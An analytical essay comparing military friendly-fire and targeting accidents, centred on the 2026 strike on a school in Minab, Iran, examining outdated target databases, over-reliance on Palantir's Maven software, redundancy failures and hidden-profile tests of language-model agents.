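In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed that the Minab site had changed and wrote remarks about it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the information to commanders.

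Accounts differ slightly on what the analyst understood. Bloomberg's sources mostly describe remarks about changes to the site. The New York Times reported that an analyst had noticed that the building appeared to be a school and had told one other person. Someone reading a note about new walls would still have to work out what the building was, while the word "school" would have been enough to take it off a target list. It is also unclear whether the analyst had the power to change the official entry, or thought that a remark in the tool would lead someone else to do so.

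The officer in Kuwait who wrote daily reports about Patriot's false tracks in 2003 was in a similar position. Both recorded a correct observation where the people who needed it did not see it.

The later reviews are harder to explain. People examined the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the target database. The Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier. If that is accurate, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the walls and the play markings had appeared. The age of the imagery alone would then not explain the error, because someone could have recognised the school in those pictures if they showed the site clearly enough.

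### The target database

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, is responsible for both MIDB and its partly automated replacement, MARS. The move to MARS is years behind schedule, and authoritative target data still come from MIDB.

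The Pentagon knew about these weaknesses. In 2020 the GAO described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". A non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established" for the many systems used in targeting. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, and the most critical ones took more than a year. The military can correct its records when it decides to, but it can hardly do so in the last days before an attack.

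According to the doctrine, MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which removes much of the protection that such a list would normally give. An officer who checked the Minab target would have been relying on the same body of intelligence that had the building listed as a naval facility. Unless someone had recorded the school there separately, the check would have found nothing. A no-strike list would have prevented the error at Kunduz, where the crew did not have one, but it would probably not have helped at Minab.

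Responsibility for the record was also divided between Central Command and the DIA. Officers at Central Command, which carried out the attack, used outdated DIA data to create the target coordinates, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. Under the doctrine, commanders are responsible for deciding to strike, but they depend on intelligence agencies for much of what they know about a target. The DIA did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the mislabelled school. Its spokesperson said its analysts draw on all sources and work closely with the commands.

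### More than a thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US and allied planners prepared for a very large first day. More than 1,000 Iranian targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order had left less time to finalise targets and created a sense of urgency.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them, but the planners of the Iran campaign were working to a schedule that their own side had set. They wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That is a real reason for speed across the campaign as a whole, but a weaker reason for hurrying the check on a single fixed building.

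The IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list, and the Minab site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The site then went through the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. These steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews.

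The many stages give less protection than they seem to, because most are meant for something other than checking that the target is correctly described. A lawyer who reads that a building is an IRGC naval facility would consider whether such a facility is a lawful target, and a specialist who matches weapons to targets would consider what it takes to destroy it. Neither has to ask whether the description is true unless something looks wrong.

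*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor, a news site, describes a further check. Human reviewers would normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. They could ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but only if they first noticed an anomaly. That comparison might well have revealed the school's walls and entrance. Military experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

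Commanders could also order target vetting. Vetting covers new imagery and any disagreement about what a place is, so it was the step best suited to catching this error. It is optional under the doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war. Whatever vetting the Minab site received did not correct the record, and the only known written sign of disagreement was in a tool not linked to the database.

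CNN's sources gave a harsher explanation, saying that senior commanders had ignored warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was out of date, for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If this is right, commanders knew about the general danger and accepted it, though they would still not have known that this particular entry was wrong. But the warnings were a good reason to check the targets nearest to civilians first, which would have been possible without repairing the whole database.

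### What Maven did

Much of this work took place in the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir Technologies. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, in a single interface. Users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. The software can also suggest targets, help rank them and recommend weapons.

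People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven was used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later stages of review. The Minab site was already misclassified when it entered Maven. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how they fit the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes. With more time, someone might have looked closely at each site, though it is impossible to say whether anyone would have noticed the school.

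Officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the artificial intelligence in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

Palantir denies any responsibility. Its spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the terms of the contract.

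Both sides could be right, since the software may have worked exactly as the contract required while its users believed it did more. In that case, the users assumed a check that was not being made, much as people in 2003 believed that the Patriot network routinely exchanged and matched tracks. Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, work at Central Command's headquarters in Florida, but their job is to keep the software running, not to verify targets. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that check for inconsistent intelligence, which suggests that the users' expectation was at least technically reasonable, even if wrong in February.

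The expectation could have made reviewers less careful, but its effect is uncertain because the same entry had passed several reviews in earlier years.

### Human analysts or artificial intelligence

In the first detailed reporting, in March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed human analysts. They said the analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the strike looked like an attack on given coordinates rather than an AI malfunction, though he had no inside knowledge.

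This reporting appeared before Central Command received the investigation report in April, but it fits most of what officials said later. The record was wrong because people had not corrected it, and there is no sign that Maven created the error. According to the September account, the error survived the last review partly because some of the staff expected software to find it. That was also a human mistake, though the software's presence made it possible.

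Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information and a simple internet search could have found the school. That depends on what information the system receives, since software that reads only the target database will repeat any errors in it. To catch the error, the software would have to compare recent images or consult public sources, and someone would have to act on the result.

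Some widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy have little bearing on the case. According to Pentagon data from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in images about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The Minab site was already on record at a fixed location, so nobody needed software to recognise it.

### Language models in Maven

Maven is a large system, and language models are only one part of it. Albergotti and Military Times both report that it included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but they disagree about what Claude did. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Military Times reports, without giving a source, that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

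Neither article connects Claude to the Minab target. Since the site passed through Maven, it is reasonable to infer that a language model might have summarised documents about it. It is much more speculative to say that the model ranked the school as a target, wrote the legal case for attacking it or left out a warning. In Bloomberg's account, the officials who criticised excessive reliance on "artificial intelligence" did not say whether they meant a language model, image recognition or Maven's software in general.

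On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. The evidence therefore supports a claim about people trusting an automated system, but not yet a claim that a language model made an error.

### The civilian-harm team

Until shortly before the war, the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm might also have looked at the site. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed whether civilians were likely to be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack.

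Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to a lack of staff and a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Because of that decision, keeping all ten people would not have been enough, since someone would also have had to ask them for a review. Their review was never mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

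The cuts removed a plausible safeguard, but it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. If a team of ten had divided the more than 1,000 targets, each member would have had over 100. A reviewer who relied on the official database for the surroundings might also have repeated its mistake. But mapping the civilian environment means looking for the kind of place that the database had missed. A reviewer who opened a recent image of the area, or searched the web for schools in Minab, would have had a good chance of finding this school.

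### Whether combining the facts would have stopped the strike

Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the target from the list if they had known it was a school. A reasonable commander with the 2019 remark and a current image would almost certainly have done the same. In this sense, the decisive information was split between the analyst, who had noticed the changes, and the planners, who knew the site was about to become a target.

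Yet the planners could have identified the school without the analyst. It was visible in commercial images and on the internet, and several people reviewed the building. The crew of the Vincennes could likewise have read the airliner's altitude from a display. Better links between databases would have helped, but so would one reviewer checking what the building was now used for instead of whether its record was in order.

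The school was also fixed, unlike the aircraft in the earlier cases, and the analyst's remark was almost seven years old. No commander had to combine reports from several radios during a fight. Distributed command failed here over years of routine work, and the haste of February 2026 removed the last chance to notice the failure.

### The United Nations finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its conclusions on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use its findings.

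The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. It rejected the explanations that a missile had gone astray or that damage had spread from an attack on the IRGC compound. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the news site Antiwar.com, describes this as intentional targeting of a school building. That is accurate about the building, but it could be misread as meaning that American planners knew it was a school, which the mission did not conclude. The mission said that they had failed to verify the target properly, that the failure went "beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had acted wilfully in the sense of being reckless. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

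After Kunduz, Central Command reasoned that a war crime usually requires intent. The UN mission considers recklessness about what a building is to be enough. On that view, the reported warnings about outdated intelligence matter, because a commander who goes ahead despite such a warning is closer to recklessness than one with no reason for doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

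The database error may not be the whole explanation. *Мисия на ООН*, a version of a Reuters report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says the mission found that the United States had intelligence about the presence of a senior Iranian commander and had not checked it sufficiently. If that refers to the school, planners had a recent reason for the attack as well as an old record. The claim is weak evidence because it is second-hand and translated.

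The US government rejected the report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Council. The Department of Defense declined to comment. Central Command denied carrying out the Lamerd strike, which the mission had also called a probable war crime.

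### The unpublished investigation

According to Bloomberg's sources, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In public, President Donald Trump first blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk missiles, which it is not known to possess. In July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Campbell had made a similar arrangement after Kunduz. Central Command has had the report since April. An official told CNN that the delay was needed to examine the causes further, because layers of mistakes went back years.

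CNN's sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so that only a few officers could see them. Commanders still attacking Iran might have learned from these interviews. By early July nobody had ordered the DIA to do the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence about a strike. One source said the DIA could not do this during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. If these accounts are right, the military's failure to share information partly caused the accident, and the military then restricted information about it.

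The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff in October that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not start as long as the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on, which was its official position in October.

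On 10 November the House considered a resolution to impeach Hegseth, mainly over the war. The resolution also cited cuts made to the civilian-harm office before the school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). The House voted 211 to 204 to send it to a committee, which effectively killed it, as CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* explains. By 4 December 2026 the elections had passed, but there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

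## What the accidents have in common and where they differ

In all six accidents, someone in the force knew, or could easily have found out, a fact that should have stopped the attack. The accidents differ in whether passing that fact on would have been enough to stop it. They also differ in how much time people had. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while American intelligence staff had years to correct the record on the school in Minab, so lack of time cannot explain all six accidents. The two Patriot shootdowns have separate rows below because their causes were different.

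| Accident | Time to decide | Fact that could have stopped it | Who had it | Would combining the facts have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes | The aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code | Anyone aboard who selected the track | Probably, though Crowe doubted it |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | 8 minutes | Friendly helicopters were flying in Iraq | The enroute controller | Almost certainly |
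| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Friendly aircraft were returning to that base | Staff who ran the airspace | Very probably |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Very short | The object was a Navy jet | Probably people outside the Patriot units | Not if only Patriot units had shared their tracks |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 68 minutes for the aircrew, under 1 minute for headquarters | The target's coordinates were the hospital's | Air headquarters | Almost certainly |
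| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear, but enough according to investigators | The carrier's jets were still returning | People elsewhere in the strike group | Almost certainly, if they knew before the launch |
| Minab, 2026 | Years | The building was a school | Possibly one analyst, and anyone who looked at recent images | Only with information from outside the target database |

### Six patterns

Information is split when people in separate roles hold facts that would have prevented the accident if anyone had put them together. The Black Hawk shootdown is the clearest example, because one controller knew about the helicopters while another was talking to the pilots who were about to fire. The Vincennes and Minab fit the pattern less well. The captain's adviser on the Vincennes could have read the altitude himself, and a reviewer at Minab could have found the school without the analyst's help.

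All six cases involve an assumed check, which is one that each role believes another has made. Wickson took his wingman's "tally two" as confirmation, and some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. But people in any large organisation rely on work they have not verified, even when nothing goes wrong, so the presence of assumed checks in all six cases is less significant than it seems.

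At Kunduz, "the objective" meant the hospital to the aircrew and the intelligence compound to the ground force. This is an example of a changed identifier, which is a track number, coordinate or label that comes to mean a different object as it passes between roles. It is less certain how much a changed identifier mattered on the Vincennes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents as fact that Rogers asked about track 4474 and that his crew truthfully reported that a Navy jet was descending. However, the timing on the ship's tapes makes this an unlikely explanation of the last false reports. At Minab, almost the reverse happened, since the label stayed the same while the building became a school.

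In a common-source error, several reviews agree only because they all rely on the same wrong record. The reviews of the Minab site are the clearest example. The two Patriot batteries that reported a missile in April 2003 would be another, if Postol's theory of interfering radars is right. Kunduz does not fit, because the no-strike database and the Afghan coordinates were both correct.

An unheard objection occurs when someone knows the truth or has a doubt but has no working channel or authority to stop the action. The gunship's camera operator and the Minab analyst were in this position. The Black Hawk case has no clear example on the day, since nobody on the AWACS is known to have doubted the pilots' identification before the pilots fired. The US Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. But according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders on the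 night of the Gettysburg shootdown saw the danger too late for the word to help.

People also suppress their own objections, as the captain of the USS Sides did when he deferred to the Vincennes. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he had judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but the Naval Institute's account differs on that point.

Only the Black Hawk case has strong evidence of practical drift, the slow departure of local practice from written procedure. Some operators on the Vincennes skipped standard radio procedure, but it is unclear how long they had been doing so. The Patriot crews did what they had been trained to do. At Kunduz, the procedure for approving plans did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list, so following the procedure more closely would not have exposed the gap.

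| Pattern | Vincennes | Black Hawks | Patriots | Kunduz | Gettysburg | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split information | Partly | Yes | Yes for the Tornado, partly for the F/A-18 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Assumed check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed identifier | Yes, but its effect is doubtful | No | No | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| Common-source error | Partly | Partly | Probably for the F/A-18 | No | Unconfirmed | Yes |
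| Unheard objection | Yes | Not on the day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practical drift | Little evidence | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

### When pooling the facts would have been enough

In the cases of the Black Hawks, the Tornado and the Kunduz hospital, the force had the correct facts, which mostly needed only to reach the right person. The Gettysburg case belongs in this group if people elsewhere in the strike group recognised the jets before the first launch, but it is unclear from the public evidence whether they did.

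Minab and the F/A-18 are different because the shared record was wrong. If every Patriot unit had sent its tracks to a single screen, the officer watching it would have seen several radars showing a missile. If every office that had reviewed the Minab site had pooled its files, most of the files would have described a naval facility, and the analyst's remark would have been one note against an official entry and several reviews. Pooling helps in such a case only if someone realises that the many matching reports have a single origin.

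The Vincennes falls between these groups. The ship's computers had the correct altitude and IFF code, but the spoken reports were wrong. An assessor who relied only on the spoken reports would have become more certain of an attack, though the recorded data would have given them good reason to doubt it.

### Why four reviewers may be little better than one

Suppose that a reviewer misses a wrong target one time in ten. If four reviewers work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

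0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's chance of missing the error comes from a shared cause, such as an outdated database entry that all four consult. That cause misleads all of them together 5 percent of the time. The other half is still independent, so the probability that all four miss the error is about

0.05 + 0.05⁴ = 0.05000625,

or 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real targeting staff.

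A single reviewer would have missed the error 10 percent of the time, and adding the other three only halved that risk to 5 percent because all four used the same database. If their errors had been independent, the three extra reviewers would have cut the risk a thousandfold. Even a hundred more reviewers using that database could not have brought it below 5 percent. But if one of the four had worked from recent photographs instead, and still missed one error in ten, the combined risk would have fallen to about 0.5 percent.

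In a campaign with 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong, a single reviewer would let one wrong target through on average. Four independent reviewers would let one through in every thousand such campaigns, and four reviewers with the shared database would let one through in every two campaigns.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it happens in machines too. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a three-engined L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in every engine after leaving Miami. Mechanics had installed a new oil plug in each engine without its O-ring, a small rubber seal. Having three engines protects against the random failure of one, but not against the same mistake on all three.

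Nobody knows how large the shared part was at Minab. But if three independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. At least three reviews left the Minab entry uncorrected, so a shared cause is much more likely than coincidence.

### The case for individual fault

According to the fragmentation thesis, these attacks happened mainly because nobody combined the information the force had. Individual fault is a serious alternative explanation in at least three cases. The ground commander at Kunduz willfully broke the rules of engagement, the F-15 pilots made one hurried pass, and the captain of the Gettysburg fired on weak evidence.

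In the Vincennes case, officials seemed at first to favour this explanation, then retreated from it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that investigators blamed the crew, not the Aegis system. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* described criticism of one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. But the same newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral Crowe said the mistakes were not due to negligence and nobody would face discipline. In a memorandum released with the US Department of Defense report, Carlucci told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure of one person, whose name is blacked out.

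According to the abstract of Snook's *Friendly Fire*, almost two years of investigation into the Black Hawk shootdown, with virtually unlimited resources, found no culprit. No court convicted anyone, but the Air Force did discipline both pilots. The lack of a conviction is evidence that many people shared the fault, but it doesn't show that everyone was careful.

One way to test for individual fault is to imagine an ordinarily careful person in the same position. At Kunduz, a commander who followed the rules of engagement would not have requested the strike. Over Iraq, a more patient pilot would probably have looked again. But replacing one person would have changed little in the Tornado and Minab cases. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado did what most crews with their training would have done, and several reviewers in turn failed to correct the Minab entry.

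Both explanations can be true of the same accident. Investigators found that the decision to fire from the Gettysburg was unreasonable and that it "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels", as the Washington Examiner quotes them.

Blame is a poor guide to causes because it depends so much on the outcome. Dulac and colleagues observe that organisations praise operators who avert a disaster by departing from procedure and punish those who cause one that way. The information needed to tell which departures will avert a disaster and which will cause one is often available only afterwards.

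### Studying only failures

All six cases are accidents, which makes it hard to establish what caused them, because the features they share may not be the causes. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) raises the same objection to research that looks only at organisations with good safety records, since the practices found there may not be the reason for the record.

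If information were split between roles in 90 percent of all military operations, including the uneventful ones, there would be a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) that six operations picked at random all had this split, even if it had nothing to do with accidents. Nobody seems to have measured the actual percentage.

Boards of inquiry examine the incidents that went wrong, so their reports contain little about the crews who had equally incomplete information and held fire. Casualty statistics do not fill this gap. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) count 6 friendly-fire deaths among 33 British deaths in Iraq between 21 March and 30 April 2003, and 19 among 139 American deaths. Friendly fire therefore caused a substantial share of the deaths, but these figures do not include cases in which crews held fire.

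Near-accidents within the same operations are better evidence, because the people, equipment and rules were similar but the outcome differed. The airborne commander who stopped an F-15 attack a week before the Black Hawk shootdown had both the missing fact and the authority to act on it, which supports the fragmentation thesis.

Alpha Battery in 2003 supports the thesis less, because its officers held fire after examining their own flight data, apparently without better information from outside. A crew that checks its own data carefully can sometimes make up for information that nobody has shared.

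### Overlapping roles on aircraft carriers

Aircraft carrier crews divide their work among many people and still launch and land aircraft with few disasters. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how crews on the USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise did this. Carriers are a standard example in research on high-reliability organisations, which manage serious hazards over long periods with few major accidents.

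To stop a landing jet with cables, an aircraft carrier's crew must set four arresting-gear engines for the jet's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening as others repeat the settings over the radio. Experienced listeners react when something departs from the routine, even though they do not follow every word. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million individual settings, and there was no record of a reportable setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

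Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority to suspend flight operations, and must do so when he sees danger. Superiors may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they do not penalise him for being wrong.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the fragmentation thesis, that dividing work is dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that divided work is dangerous when nobody combines the results, because carrier crews hear the same communication circuits, know one another's jobs and can stop the operation. In the accidents, at least one of these conditions was usually missing.

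Rochlin and his colleagues were also impressed that the ships of a battle group could separate, rejoin and still work well together. They thought this required experienced people and enough time at sea, and worried that budget cuts might lead the Navy to deploy units that were not fully trained. The accident on the Gettysburg, which had sailed and trained little with its group, is consistent with their warning.

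Leveson and colleagues doubt that these lessons apply widely, because the researchers who drew them watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather without serious consequences. In war, safety competes with the mission. Dulac and colleagues cite the Vincennes as evidence that combat affects performance, although it was a cruiser defending itself, not a carrier landing aircraft. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

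They also point out that a deck sailor can intervene only to abort a landing. Aborting is nearly always safe, so he does not need to understand the rest of the operation. Holding fire is not always as safe. A rule letting anyone halt an attack would have done very little harm over northern Iraq, at Kunduz and at Minab. It could have been dangerous on the Vincennes, on the Gettysburg and in the Patriot batteries, where crews believed they might die if they waited.

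### Perrow's objection to added safeguards

Charles Perrow (1999) is more pessimistic. He argues in *Normal Accidents* that a major accident is almost inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to recover.

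Perrow argues that extra warnings and safeguards may not help, because they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. For example, engineers installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor core melted.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits this argument well, because keeping launchers on standby as a precaution interacted with Patriot's automatic mode in a way that the officer who ordered them ready apparently did not foresee. Minab fits much less well, because the error stayed in a database for years and its effects did not spread quickly.

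Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling matter but reject the claim that whole industries are bound to have accidents. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate, although Perrow put both among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred some systems' complexity from how often they failed, which would make part of his argument circular.

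They also criticise him for treating redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Designers can instead remove a hazard or keep the system's parts from affecting one another. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. The safe corridors for returning aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended after 2003 would work similarly, because a Patriot crew would less often have to judge whether a returning aircraft was friendly. This remedy is easy to overlook if fragmentation is seen as the only problem, because it does not depend on anyone combining facts at the last moment.

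### Sagan on redundancy and shirking

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argues that adding guards at nuclear facilities can reduce security in three ways. A shared weakness can defeat all the guards, each guard may shirk because others are on duty, and feeling safer may encourage people to take more risks. His argument also applies to people who review targets.

In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, who writes about design and human error, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. This is a guess, and if they all relied on the same drawings, an error in those drawings would explain the failure equally well.

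How much harm shirking does depends on how strong it is. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one effective guard can stop an attack, then n guards who are each effective with probability e have a combined effectiveness of

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Two guards at 60 percent each reach 84 percent together. Five guards at 15 percent each reach only 56 percent, and with six the total falls to zero.

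Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows that the result depends on these assumptions. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.95, five guards together are about 99 percent effective. There were no public data to show which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn also notes that having more people can make a two-person rule possible, and that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

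An experiment gives more direct evidence of shirking. The participants in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) watched and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who shared the work and expected only the team's result to count each made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the effect disappeared and pairs outperformed individuals.

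People in a laboratory face none of the danger of combat, but their setting resembles an office where several people review the same target. The result also suggests that it would help to record who made each check and tell that person what they missed.

Shirking is harder to show in the six accidents. Like the AWACS crew, the many people who received the Kunduz hospital's coordinates may have noticed a problem and left it to others, or may never have noticed it.

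### Whether a single assessor would have done better

On the Vincennes, one person, Golf Whiskey, was already responsible for assessing the whole air-defence situation, but he was overloaded and misinformed. Giving one person this responsibility is the obvious remedy for fragmentation, yet it did not prevent that accident.

One person could not have assessed the whole first day of the Iran campaign. Checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours would have left less than three minutes for each, even without sleep. An assessor who relied on the target database would also have seen a naval facility at Minab, as the earlier reviewers did.

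By Perrow's argument, giving one operator all the data may only add to the confusion in a system whose interactions operators cannot immediately understand. Leveson and colleagues accept that people on the spot must make some urgent decisions, but argue that these decisions are safe only if they take account of the whole system. The usual solution is to work out safe responses in advance and train crews to use them, but these responses can't cover every situation. Crews who have to improvise still need information from outside their own unit.

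In several of the accidents, though, someone could have prevented the attack without understanding the whole situation. At Kunduz, a staff officer needed to compare two sets of coordinates. On the AWACS, someone needed to ask whether the helicopters could be the unknown radar contact. On the Gettysburg, the crew needed to know whether all the jets had landed. A person assigned to one such check would have a much easier task than someone trying to follow the entire battle.

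The comparison also needs a source that does not share the error. For the F/A-18, this meant aircraft positions from outside the Patriot network, and for Minab, a recent photograph or the school's website.

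## How language-model agents perform when each holds part of the information

An accident investigator can only estimate whether someone with all the facts would have held fire, but researchers can directly test how dividing information affects language-model agents. They divide the facts of a problem among several agents, give a single agent all the facts, and compare how often the group and the single agent get it right. So far they have used puzzles, financial research, programming and other office work, not air defence or targeting.

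### The hidden-profile test

The most relevant test is the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in social psychology in 1985. The facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option. Other facts, each known to only one member, reveal the right option if the group combines them. Members aren't told which of their facts the others lack.

Human groups do poorly when each member holds part of the information. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise research showing that people mention and repeat shared facts more than facts only one person knows, so discussion often strengthens the group's first preference. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that these groups were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full set of facts.

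Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose that each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact known to one person then comes up 30 percent of the time, but a fact known to all four members comes up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

In a group of seven, the shared fact comes up 92 percent of the time, and the private fact still only 30 percent.

### Fifteen models on 65 tasks

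*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the test into HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

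Each agent also has one private fact. The first agent's fact is that the water level is just below the bridge to West City, and the second's is that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third's is that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth's is that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

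No private fact in this task is enough to settle the answer on its own. Other tasks are simpler, such as one reproduced in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), where a single agent knows that the road to the officially listed refuge has washed out, which is enough to reject that refuge.

Li and his co-authors first compared people with agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on three tasks. With all the facts, the agents chose correctly 73 percent of the time and people 60 percent. When the facts were divided and had to be pooled through discussion, the agents fell to 23 percent and people to 39 percent.

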